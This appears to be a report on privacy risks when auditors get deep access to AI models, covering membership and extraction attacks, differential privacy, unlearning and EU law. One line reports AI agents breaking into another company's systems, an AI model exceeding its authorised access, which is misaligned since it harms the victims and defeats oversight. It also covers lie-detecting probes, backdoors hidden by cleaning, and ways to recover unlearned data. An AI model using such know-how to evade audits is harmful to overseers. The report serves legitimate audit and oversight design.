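Trained models are harder to check before release than tables, which a checker can inspect for small cells and for differences from tables released earlier. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models as work for specialists, with many issues still unresolved. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* that researchers have often been unable to take their models out. Auditors will face the same problem, because a probe or sparse autoencoder trained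 on the activations of private records is itself a model trained on private data, and an auditor may want to take it away to use on later versions of the developer's model.

Smith and colleagues offer a set of tools, SACRO-ML, that checks a model in two stages before release:

1. Before training, it warns the researcher about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts records into groups and makes one prediction for each. If a group may contain a single person, the prediction can reveal that person's value, so the environment's staff can set a larger minimum.
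2. After training, it attacks the model and writes a report for the staff. The attacks include LiRA and a membership test that uses the true lists of training and test records, which a real attacker would not have.

The second membership test is meant to show the worst case, because nobody can recall a model after its release or predict what attacks will follow. SACRO-ML also tests for attribute inference. It removes one value from each record, checks how often the model can be used to fill it in correctly, and divides the success rate on training records by the rate on test records. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a leak, so rates of 12% and 10%, which give a ratio of 1.2, would count.

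The tools would need work before they suited AI audits. They cover small models such as decision trees and simple neural networks. Both membership tests use a model's predictions rather than its weights, which anyone who takes the model away would also have. The theory described earlier doesn't establish how much more the weights might reveal.

A developer can also plant invented records, each with a unique name or number, among the private ones. A planted record in results awaiting release signals a problem, and a simple text search can find it. Before the audit starts, the developer can also hire someone to try to recover the planted records through the auditor's interface. Planted records don't prevent leaks, though, and a text search won't find one that has leaked as a loss or a gradient. An auditor looking for one real patient's record may never touch a planted one. Planted records can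 test what the model has memorized only if the developer added them before training.

When auditors work on site, copying files is harder and suspicious behaviour is easier to notice. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work to remote access for this reason, but think governments would resist letting foreign inspectors into sensitive facilities. On-site auditors can still remember a patient's name and diagnosis, or the names of a developer's main data sources, though not a gradient with a billion entries. Working on site also doesn't guarantee deep access. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

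### What the limits cost

How much these limits harm an audit depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Goyal and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and how much of the audited model the probe could access.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. Both tasks used more than a thousand small classifiers. In the third task, the probe judged whether replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, were lies.

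| Task | More queries | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting lies | AUC rose by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUC rose by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | AUC rose by 0.13 with the layer nearest the output, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |
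| Detecting manipulated answers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped | AUC was 0.50 from predictions alone, then rose by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first |

A fairness auditor who can query the model many times loses little without internal access, but a tight limit on queries would hurt the audit. For lie detection, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer raised it to 0.98. Mistral, one of the language models, was an exception because deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing layers. Manipulated answers were undetectable from predictions alone, and the layer closest to the input added evidence that later layers had lost. This matters especially for remote audits,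 where the auditor has to trust the answers that the developer's server returns.

Opening only the last layer to an auditor who is looking for lies does little to protect private text because, as the previous section showed, the activations from one layer can be enough to recover it. Sharing averaged and compressed activations is more promising. The probes in the experiment still gained 0.13 when they used an average over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers, instead of the activations for each token. A developer could offer activations in this form, which should reveal less of the wording, although nobody appears to have tested how much text an attacker could recover from it.

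Rules borrowed from health research might be too strict for lie-detection probes, the smallest of which had about 1,200 weights. For a regression trained on 3,000 transcripts, DataSHIELD's default limit allows only 990 weights, so it would refuse a probe of that size.

The results come from three tasks, two of which used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to weights, gradients or training data, so the experiment can't show what an audit loses when a developer withholds them. The lie detectors also worked much less well on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.99 on familiar ones, and extra access sometimes made them worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. An auditor who has to detect such lies might benefit more from varied examples than from access to more layers.

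### Auditors who are looking for leaks

Tlaie and Farrell say that outside evaluators should run membership inference and try to reconstruct training samples, to check whether a model complies with privacy law. The limits described above would block many of these tests. Auditors can't run most membership tests without the loss on passages of their choice. If a filter removes recited text, a model that has memorized a whole novel will appear not to have done so. An auditor limited to 100 replies has less than a 10% chance of seeing a passage that the model writes once in a thousand attempts. A developer could then pass a privacy audit because the auditor couldn't run the necessary tests.

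One option is to run the attack on the developer's server and release only its success rate, much as SACRO-ML does. The auditor writes the attack, and the developer supplies training records and comparable records from outside the training set. The server then reports, say, the share of training records the attack identifies at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the auditor can't change the set of records, a rate calculated over 10,000 records reveals very little about any one of them. But the developer chooses the records, and the tests on OLMo 2 showed that badly matched groups can hide a serious leak. The auditor should set the rules for matching the groups and have the server check whether a classifier given only the text can tell them apart.

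Auditors can also try to extract made-up records planted in the training data. They can use every method available, including gradients and fine-tuning, because extracting a planted record harms nobody. The same attack may also extract real records, so the developer would have to withhold any part of the results that doesn't match a planted one. Planted records may not be typical of real ones, however. A random number is easier to recognize in a model's output than a sentence from a letter, and the model may memorize it more or less readily. A developer that knows which records are planted could also treat them differently in training, so ideally an independent body would create them and keep the list secret.

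Copyright audits are easier to run under restrictions when the auditor already has the work. A publisher can submit a novel, and the server can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce each passage and return the share of passages whose likelihood exceeds a threshold. The auditor sees no one else's text. This method doesn't help find copied works that nobody has complained about yet. To find those, the server could compare the training data with a large catalogue and return a list of matching titles, but the list would expose the developer's sources, which the developer may want to keep secret.

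The objection still partly holds. An auditor who develops a new attack has to look at individual results, because a count of 50-token matches doesn't show whether the model has reproduced private letters or a standard software licence. The developer's staff could sort the matches, but they have an interest in the result. A reviewer independent of both sides could read a sample on the developer's premises and report only how many matches were private. This would still expose any private text in the sample, but only to that reviewer.

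## Reducing what there is to leak: differential privacy, deduplication and unlearning

Restricting an auditor's queries leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who gets past the restrictions can still find whatever it memorized. A developer can instead train the model to retain less about each record. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee, but it considerably reduces the model's quality. Removing duplicates, filtering out personal data and suppressing memorized text reduce quality less but provide no guarantee.

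### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a developer runs the same partly random procedure on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Differential privacy can be applied to training, with the finished weights as the result. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. If a result has a 1% chance without a certain patient's letter in the training data and δ is negligible, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, or 7.4% when ε is 2.

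A limit on membership tests follows directly. Let S contain every model that would lead an attacker to flag the letter as training data. The probability of S is the false-positive rate if the letter was absent and the true-positive rate if it was present, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound, which holds for any test, however much computation the attacker has. For large ε, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives a slightly tighter bound: TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR). The table gives the lower of the two bounds, with δ close to zero.

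| ε | Most members any test can find at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

LiRA found 8.4% of the members of CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be impossible against a model trained with an ε of 2. An ε of 8 would allow almost any detection rate at that false-positive rate.

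Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Purchase-100 with an ε of 10. A loss test identified 7.8% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, although the guarantee would have allowed an attack to identify nearly all of them. A stronger attack might have found more. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the gap. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows every record except one, while most attackers know only roughly what kind of people are in the data. Against an attacker with only this rough knowledge, the paper found cases in which an ε of 7.5 protects as well as an ε of 0.1 does in the worst case. An auditor who has received part of the training data is closer to the worst case.

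The stated ε also depends on how the developer calculates it. For the same Purchase-100 classifier, one accounting method gave an ε of 10 and a cruder one gave 8,421. An audit agreement that relies on differential privacy should therefore specify ε, δ, the accounting method and what counts as one record.

### Private training

The usual way to train a model privately is called DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

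1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, which is called clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and the batch has two examples. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The resulting gradients add up to (0.9, 0.4), which the noise might change to (1.4, −0.3). Clipping keeps an unusual record from dominating the update, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

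DP-SGD protects the training data even from someone with the full weights. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, explain that the standard analysis assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update. An auditor with a checkpoint from every training step sees no more than that. The auditor can also steer the model, fine-tune it or compute gradients on chosen prompts without weakening the guarantee, because computation on a differentially private result cannot make it less private unless it uses the private data again. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticizes DP-SGD for defending against someone who holds the weights when a deployed model exposes only its outputs. That defence is right for a white-box audit, where the auditor can access the weights.

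The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover anything the developer computes from the private records without noise. Raw gradients, activations saved from private text and the documents returned by an attribution tool are as revealing as they would be without it. Optimizer state is covered if the optimizer received only the noisy gradients.

Too little noise makes the worst-case guarantee weak. Ertan and van Dijk proved that for one pass over shuffled data with M updates, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) to avoid a substantial leak. This threshold is 0.21 for 100,000 updates. Below it, an attacker who sees every update could, in the worst case, identify about 73% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 27% of other examples. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already made models much less accurate.

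### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that Google released in September 2025, appears to be the largest language model with published weights that was trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google has also used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion weights, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026).

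VaultGemma needed very large batches. Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and together the updates made roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. With σ set to 0.614, the noise added to a billion weights has a total length of about 19,400 times C. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to 0.04 times C, small enough for the model to learn. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, it would be 19 times C, far longer than the average of the clipped gradients can be.

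The next table compares VaultGemma with a similar model trained without differential privacy and with GPT-2, released in 2019. The first three rows are benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues. The last row is from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and used software to check the claims in them.

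| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Private training reduced the model's quality by about as much as five years of progress had added. Ramesh and colleagues found that it also makes models less certain about the next word, which makes false statements more likely. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With an ε of 13 or less, the model failed to learn even facts repeated 900 times during training. The training set had only a few hundred sentences, though, and noise does more damage when there is little data to average it over.

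The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain part of a document or several short documents. It applies to each repeated sequence separately, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times. If five sequences contain the same telephone number, the limit on what the model can reveal about that number rises from e² (about 7) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000), which is too high to protect it in practice. A hospital would protect patients better by treating all of one patient's notes as a single record and clipping the notes' combined gradient.

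Tests of memorization show how much the unit of privacy matters. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization in its continuations. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appeared at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on similar data. The researchers could not check how often these passages appeared in VaultGemma's own training data, but one would expect this result from a guarantee that treats each copy as a separate record.

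Many developers would find it more practical to train the general model normally and fine-tune it privately. This protects a hospital's letters if they appear only in the fine-tuning data. It doesn't remove anything the model memorized earlier, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Private fine-tuning also reduces quality, by an amount that depends on the data. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new encyclopedia articles, the share of correct claims about AI was 37.7% without privacy and 31.6% with an ε of 8, slightly below the 32.9% before fine-tuning. For science articles, the share fell only from 56.1% to 53.5% with privacy.

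### Adding noise to the answers

A developer that doesn't want to retrain its model can add noise to the auditor's results. Suppose an auditor asks how many hidden records in a group meet some condition. One record can change the count by at most 1, so the server can make the answer ε-differentially private by adding Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε.

Each answer spends part of a privacy budget. Under basic composition, the epsilons add up, so 100 answers with an ε of 0.1 give a total of 10. More advanced accounting brings this down to about 6.3 if the developer accepts a δ of one in a million. The total must also include answers to other auditors, who might pool their results. A developer who fixes the total at 1 has to add more noise to each answer as the number of questions grows:

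| Questions | ε for each answer | Average error in a count | Error as a share of 10,000 records | Error as a share of 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 50% |

Rates over thousands of records, such as the success rate of a privacy attack or the difference in error rates between two large groups of patients, therefore stay accurate, but results for small groups do not. Averages also stay accurate if the server caps each value. With losses capped at 10 and an ε of 0.1, the average loss over 10,000 records would be off by about 0.01. The same noise stops the differencing attack described in the previous section. For groups of about 1,000 records, each average would be off by about 0.1, and the attacker's subtraction would magnify that error to about 100, hiding a loss of 1.0.

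Differential privacy degrades gradients badly because it adds noise to every entry. For a model with a billion weights and a σ of 1, the server would have to average over more than 30,000 records before the noise vector was shorter than C, the maximum length of the average gradient. A small probe is much easier to protect. An auditor could have the server train one on hidden activations with DP-SGD, and several thousand records might be enough if the probe had only a few hundred weights. Differential privacy would make lists of the passages that most strongly activate a feature useless, since their purpose is to display individual records.

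Neither limiting queries nor adding noise to the answers protects text that the model has memorized. If an auditor asks for the model's loss on the text of a letter, the amount of noise to add depends on how much one training record might have changed that loss, which is hard to calculate.

### Removing duplicates and personal data

Repetition makes memorization much more likely, and removing duplicates is one of the easiest protections against it. Nikhil Kandpal and co-authors found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on records containing personal data. The model reproduced 77% of the records in full when the training data contained three copies of each, and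 all of them when it contained eight.

Deduplication also makes a guarantee like VaultGemma's more meaningful, because fewer people then have data in more than one sequence. Deduplication is less effective against membership tests, which found some problems that appeared only once or twice in OLMo 2's training data. Software that looks for identical passages will miss a telephone number that appears in many different emails.

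Filtering removes personal data before training. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. If a developer masks a phone number everywhere in the training data, no later attack can extract it from the weights. This is safer than redacting only the auditor's copies of the documents, because a model trained on the originals can often fill in the blanks. But a filter that caught 98% of a million phone numbers would miss 20,000, and masking names doesn't hide a person described in a letter as the only surgeon in a small town.

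### Suppressing memorized text

A developer can also try to prevent memorization during training or block it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared many such methods on small test models. One of them, loss truncation, ignores the training examples with the highest loss. It stopped a language model from reproducing randomly altered text, but in a model trained on arithmetic it reduced reproduction only from 34.6% to 30.6%.

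Their own method changes the model's activations as it writes, leaving the weights alone. To find out where the model is reciting, they compare the probability it gives each token with the probability from a reference model that has seen the text less often. From this they calculate two vectors: u, which detects recitation, and v, which corrects it. If the product u · h is larger than a threshold in either direction, the software changes the activation h:

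h → h − β(u · h)v

The constant β sets the strength of the correction. On Pythia-6.9B, the method cut the share of test passages that the model reproduced exactly from 89.3% to 7.0%, but it also made the model worse at predicting other text, raising perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2. On the model fine-tuned on personal records, the method reduced full reproduction from 77% to 1% for records with three copies, but only from 100% to 84% for those with eight.

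Marchyok and colleagues similarly tried subtracting the vectors they had added to draw out personal data. In most tests, this reduced the number of items extracted from GPT-Neo by a factor of between 1.08 and 5. The model's writing also deteriorated in the tests with the largest reductions.

Both methods can protect against customers, who can't change how the developer runs the model, but an auditor with the weights can run it without the correction.

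### Why unlearning often fails against white-box access

The surest way to remove a record's influence on a model is to retrain the model without that record, but this is too expensive for most large models. Developers therefore use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to make chosen passages less probable. This can also make the model much less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an unlearning method called NPO reduced reproduction in the arithmetic model from 34.6% to 0.6%, but accuracy fell from 97% to 27%.

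Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities may leave the text recoverable. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and co-authors tested such methods and found that the models still had, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory, raised this to 83%. Unlearning had moved the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. For example, a weight that moves from 0.52 to 0.54 still rounds to 0.5 if that is the nearest permitted value. A customer can't round a commercial model's weights, but an auditor with a copy can do it easily.

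Refusal training has a similar weakness. Fine-tuning can bring back the text it hides, as Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 with Murakami's novels. Unlearning can even draw attention to what the developer wanted to hide if the auditor can compare the weights from before and after the procedure.

A developer who wants to rely on unlearning should therefore test it against the access the auditor will have, including fine-tuning and rounding. Passing these tests would not rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

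### The trouble with auditing a cleaned copy

The developer might clean only the auditor's copy, not the deployed model. Customers would avoid the loss of quality, but the auditor would examine a different model from the one they use. For instance, a privately trained copy could make more false statements than the original, so an auditor measuring the reliability of medical advice would underestimate how reliable the deployed model is.

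Cleaning can also remove the behaviour that the auditor is looking for. Some of the small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had backdoors, which make a model produce a memorized output when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their method reduced how often the models produced these outputs from about 100% to zero. An auditor who received only the cleaned version would have found no backdoor, although the original still had one. The problem is even more direct in a privacy or copyright audit, because the cleaning removes the evidence.

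The auditor could run the same prompts through the cleaned copy and the deployed model and compare the replies. Large differences would show that the copy is a poor substitute, but matching replies would not rule out a behaviour that none of the prompts triggered. Comparing cryptographic hashes wouldn't help, because any change to the weights changes the hash. The auditor might instead develop tests on the cleaned copy, then submit them to run on the deployed model under the developer's controls.

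The problem disappears if the developer deploys the cleaned model to everyone. Deduplication and filtering happen before training, so the auditor and the customers get the same model by default. With private training, customers would have to accept the lower quality too. That may be reasonable for a model fine-tuned on patients' letters, but it is much harder to justify for a general model trained mostly on public web pages.

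## Data protection, copyright and trade-secret law

A developer that gives an auditor white-box access to its model may also be disclosing other people's letters, songs and medical details from the training data. Whether this is legal depends partly on whether the weights count as containing that material, and regulators and courts disagree about that.

### Whether a model contains personal data

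The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about a person if the holder of the information, or somebody else, could identify that person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means qualifies depends on the cost, the time and the technology available. All other information is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

A training record that names a patient is plainly personal data. For models, the leading statement is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the data: that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or not.

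The opinion says that regulators should consider people who can reach the model directly as well as those who only send it prompts, and that they may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. A filter on the model's replies may give no protection against someone who has the weights. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document the claim, and passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

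Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that storing a language model involves no personal data, although the model's replies may contain some. The name "Mia Müller" enters a model as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights record how such fragments tend to follow one another, which the authority regards as information about language and not about Ms Müller.

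Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can recover a name and the facts attached to it, and extraction experiments show that this is sometimes possible. Storing the name in fragments that do not individually refer to anyone does not rule out personal data, since a text file also stores a name as separate letters. The EDPB likewise considers that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

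Hamburg also argued that extraction is not a means reasonably likely to be used, because it takes expertise, may break German law, and requires the original training data to tell memorised text from invented text. Hamburg knew of an attack that cost only $200 in queries, but objected that this figure left out labour and checking. These obstacles are real for most members of the public, but an auditor has the expertise, the developer's permission, and sometimes the training data. Deeper access therefore undermines Hamburg's second argument, though not its first.

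The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats data in a model as personal only if the model has memorized it and someone is reasonably likely to use the prompt that extracts it.

### When the answer depends on the recipient

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since confirmed, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), that the same information can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each carried a random code that only the SRB could match to a name. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

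The court held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

The case did not involve an AI model, but the same reasoning applies to one. Suppose a hospital removes the names from its patients' letters and fine-tunes a model on them. An auditor who sees only the model's average error rate can't identify anyone, but an auditor who has the weights and a list of admission dates might extract a letter and identify the patient. The model could then be personal data for the second auditor even if the first received no personal data.

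The court said that when a holder of impersonal information gives it to someone with the means to identify people, the information can become personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the original holder. A developer that gives its model's weights to an extraction specialist therefore can't rely on never having tried to extract anything itself to argue that the weights are impersonal.

In July 2026 the EDPB applied this ruling in draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it may still change after public consultation. Several points matter for audits:

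- A contract that forbids the recipient to identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition. It can only support technical measures.
- A recipient who lacks the skill to identify people but could easily hire someone with it still has the means.
- An attack need not be certain to succeed, but it must give enough confidence to single a person out and treat them differently.

The last point makes the base rate, the share of candidates who are in the training data, legally relevant, because a membership test's positive results are much more reliable when that share is high. An auditor with a long list of names might therefore have no effective means of identifying anyone in the training data, while an auditor who already had good reason to suspect that a few people's data was used might have one.

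The draft also suggests a way to tell whether an inference about a person comes from that person's data. The developer can produce the result twice, with and without the person's records, and see whether the inference works only when the records are included. Differential privacy limits the difference between these two cases, so a small epsilon is good evidence of anonymity. Neither EDPB document sets a value of epsilon that would be enough.

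| What the auditor receives | Is it personal data for the auditor? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Training records that name people | Yes | Settled |
| A reply that gives facts about a real person | Generally yes | Hamburg and the EDPB agree that the GDPR covers such replies |
| Activations or gradients computed on one patient's letter | Yes, if the auditor could recover the letter and identify the patient | Argued by analogy with the Deloitte case |
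| Weights that have memorized personal data | Yes if extraction is a realistic possibility, according to the EDPB; no, according to Hamburg | Disputed |
| An average over thousands of records, with strong differential privacy | Probably not | Depends on epsilon and on what else the auditor has |

EU data protection law is under revision. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).

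### Duties of the developer and the auditor

Where the GDPR applies, the auditor's duties depend on who decides the purpose and methods of the audit. An auditor that follows the developer's instructions is a "processor" and needs a contract that sets out those instructions. It must treat any data that is personal for the developer as personal, even if it couldn't identify anyone itself. An auditor that chooses its own questions and methods is a "controller". Whether the data is personal then depends on whether the auditor could identify people from it, and the auditor has a controller's full duties for any personal data. Many outside auditors fall between these two roles, so the parties should settle their roles before the audit starts.

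Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. For a private audit, the most likely basis is a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, specific and real. The use must also be necessary for that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh the interest. The use is necessary only if no less intrusive method would work, so the technical alternatives in earlier sections can affect whether it is lawful. If the auditor could answer its question equally well with a probe trained on public conversations, the developer would struggle to justify sharing activations from private ones. Using health records also requires one of the exemptions listed in the GDPR, which do not include legitimate interest.

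The EDPB also expects an organization that deploys another company's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. It is unclear how far this expectation extends to auditors, whose job may be to make that check. If it were applied strictly to them, they would be unable to examine the models that most need an audit.

The developer must inform people of the recipients of their data. In the Deloitte case, the court held that this duty applies when the organization collects the data, whether or not the recipient will be able to identify anyone. A hospital that may later bring in auditors should therefore mention them in its privacy notice. For data gathered from the web, the GDPR makes an exception where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB interprets this exception narrowly. Public authorities carrying out a particular inquiry do not count as recipients,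 so the notice need not list them.

Both sides must also keep the data secure, and a controller normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. If a test produces a real person's telephone number, the auditor should record only that this happened, unless the audit needs the number itself.

### Whether the weights contain copies

Copyright raises a similar question about the weights, and two courts answered it differently within a week.

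On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the case concerned lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court found copying both inside the model and in its replies.

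The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Munich court considered it irrelevant that the model stored the lyrics as probabilities, because the model could still reproduce them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100%. At 99% per token, a model has a 61% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly on one attempt. An auditor who can read token probabilities can therefore produce the kind of evidence a copyright owner needs.

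OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law that permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling a training set, but did not extend it to lyrics that stay in the finished model, since keeping them there serves no further analysis.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected the main copyright claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making its image model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that a model is not an infringing copy if it has never stored a copy of a photograph.

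The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs, whereas the Munich court had evidence that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. If a claimant in London proved that a model had memorized a whole novel, the case would raise a question that *Getty* did not decide.

Neither judgment was final when issued. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". OpenAI's appeal against the Munich judgment was still pending on 31 July 2026. That day the same court largely found for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the case was mainly about whether Suno could train on six songs without a licence. The Suno judgment was also open to appeal. The Munich court did not refer the OpenAI case to the Court of Justice, which could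 have settled the point of EU law.

The dispute matters most for an audit when the auditor downloads the weights, because if the weights contain copies of songs, each download makes another copy. Hogan Lovells notes that the Munich order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, so storing the weights on a German auditor's own server could raise the same problem. Remote access avoids this because the weights stay where they are. German law allows courts and public authorities to copy works for use in their proceedings, but a private auditor has no equally clear exception.

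### Official evaluations under the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. The Commission may do this to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents the developer has supplied are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a developer that refuses.

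Article 92 does not mention weights, activations or training data. The Commission could argue that "appropriate technical means" include anything necessary for the evaluation, and a developer could reply that lawmakers would have named developers' most valuable files if they had meant to include them. Before requesting access, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Implementing rules in force since August 2026 govern the procedure, including how the Commission selects and involves experts.

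Article 78 imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code. The authorities may request only the data strictly necessary for their task, and they must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it. These duties limit what evaluators do with training data after they have seen it, but Article 78 prescribes no particular safeguard, such as a secure room or noise in the results. The Commission must also follow the data protection rules for EU institutions, which the court interpreted in the Deloitte case.

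### Keeping a trade secret while sharing it

The make-up of a training set can be a trade secret. Under the EU's 2016 directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Anything the developer has published no longer qualifies. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so some facts about data sources are already public.

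Giving an auditor access to a trade secret does not end its legal protection if the auditor has a duty of confidentiality, but it may if the auditor has no such duty. The US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that someone who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the right to it. A developer should therefore have a signed confidentiality agreement before access begins and be able to show who had access to what. The law requires reasonable security, not perfect security, and what is reasonable depends on the value of the secret and the cost of protecting it.

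A promise not to disclose documents may be too narrow for white-box access. The EU Trade Secrets Directive allows people to learn a trade secret by studying and testing an object they lawfully possess, unless they have a legal duty not to. An auditor with the weights might use dataset inference to work out that a third of the training data came from one publisher, without seeing a confidential document. The agreement should therefore restrict what the auditor may try to infer as well as what they may reveal.

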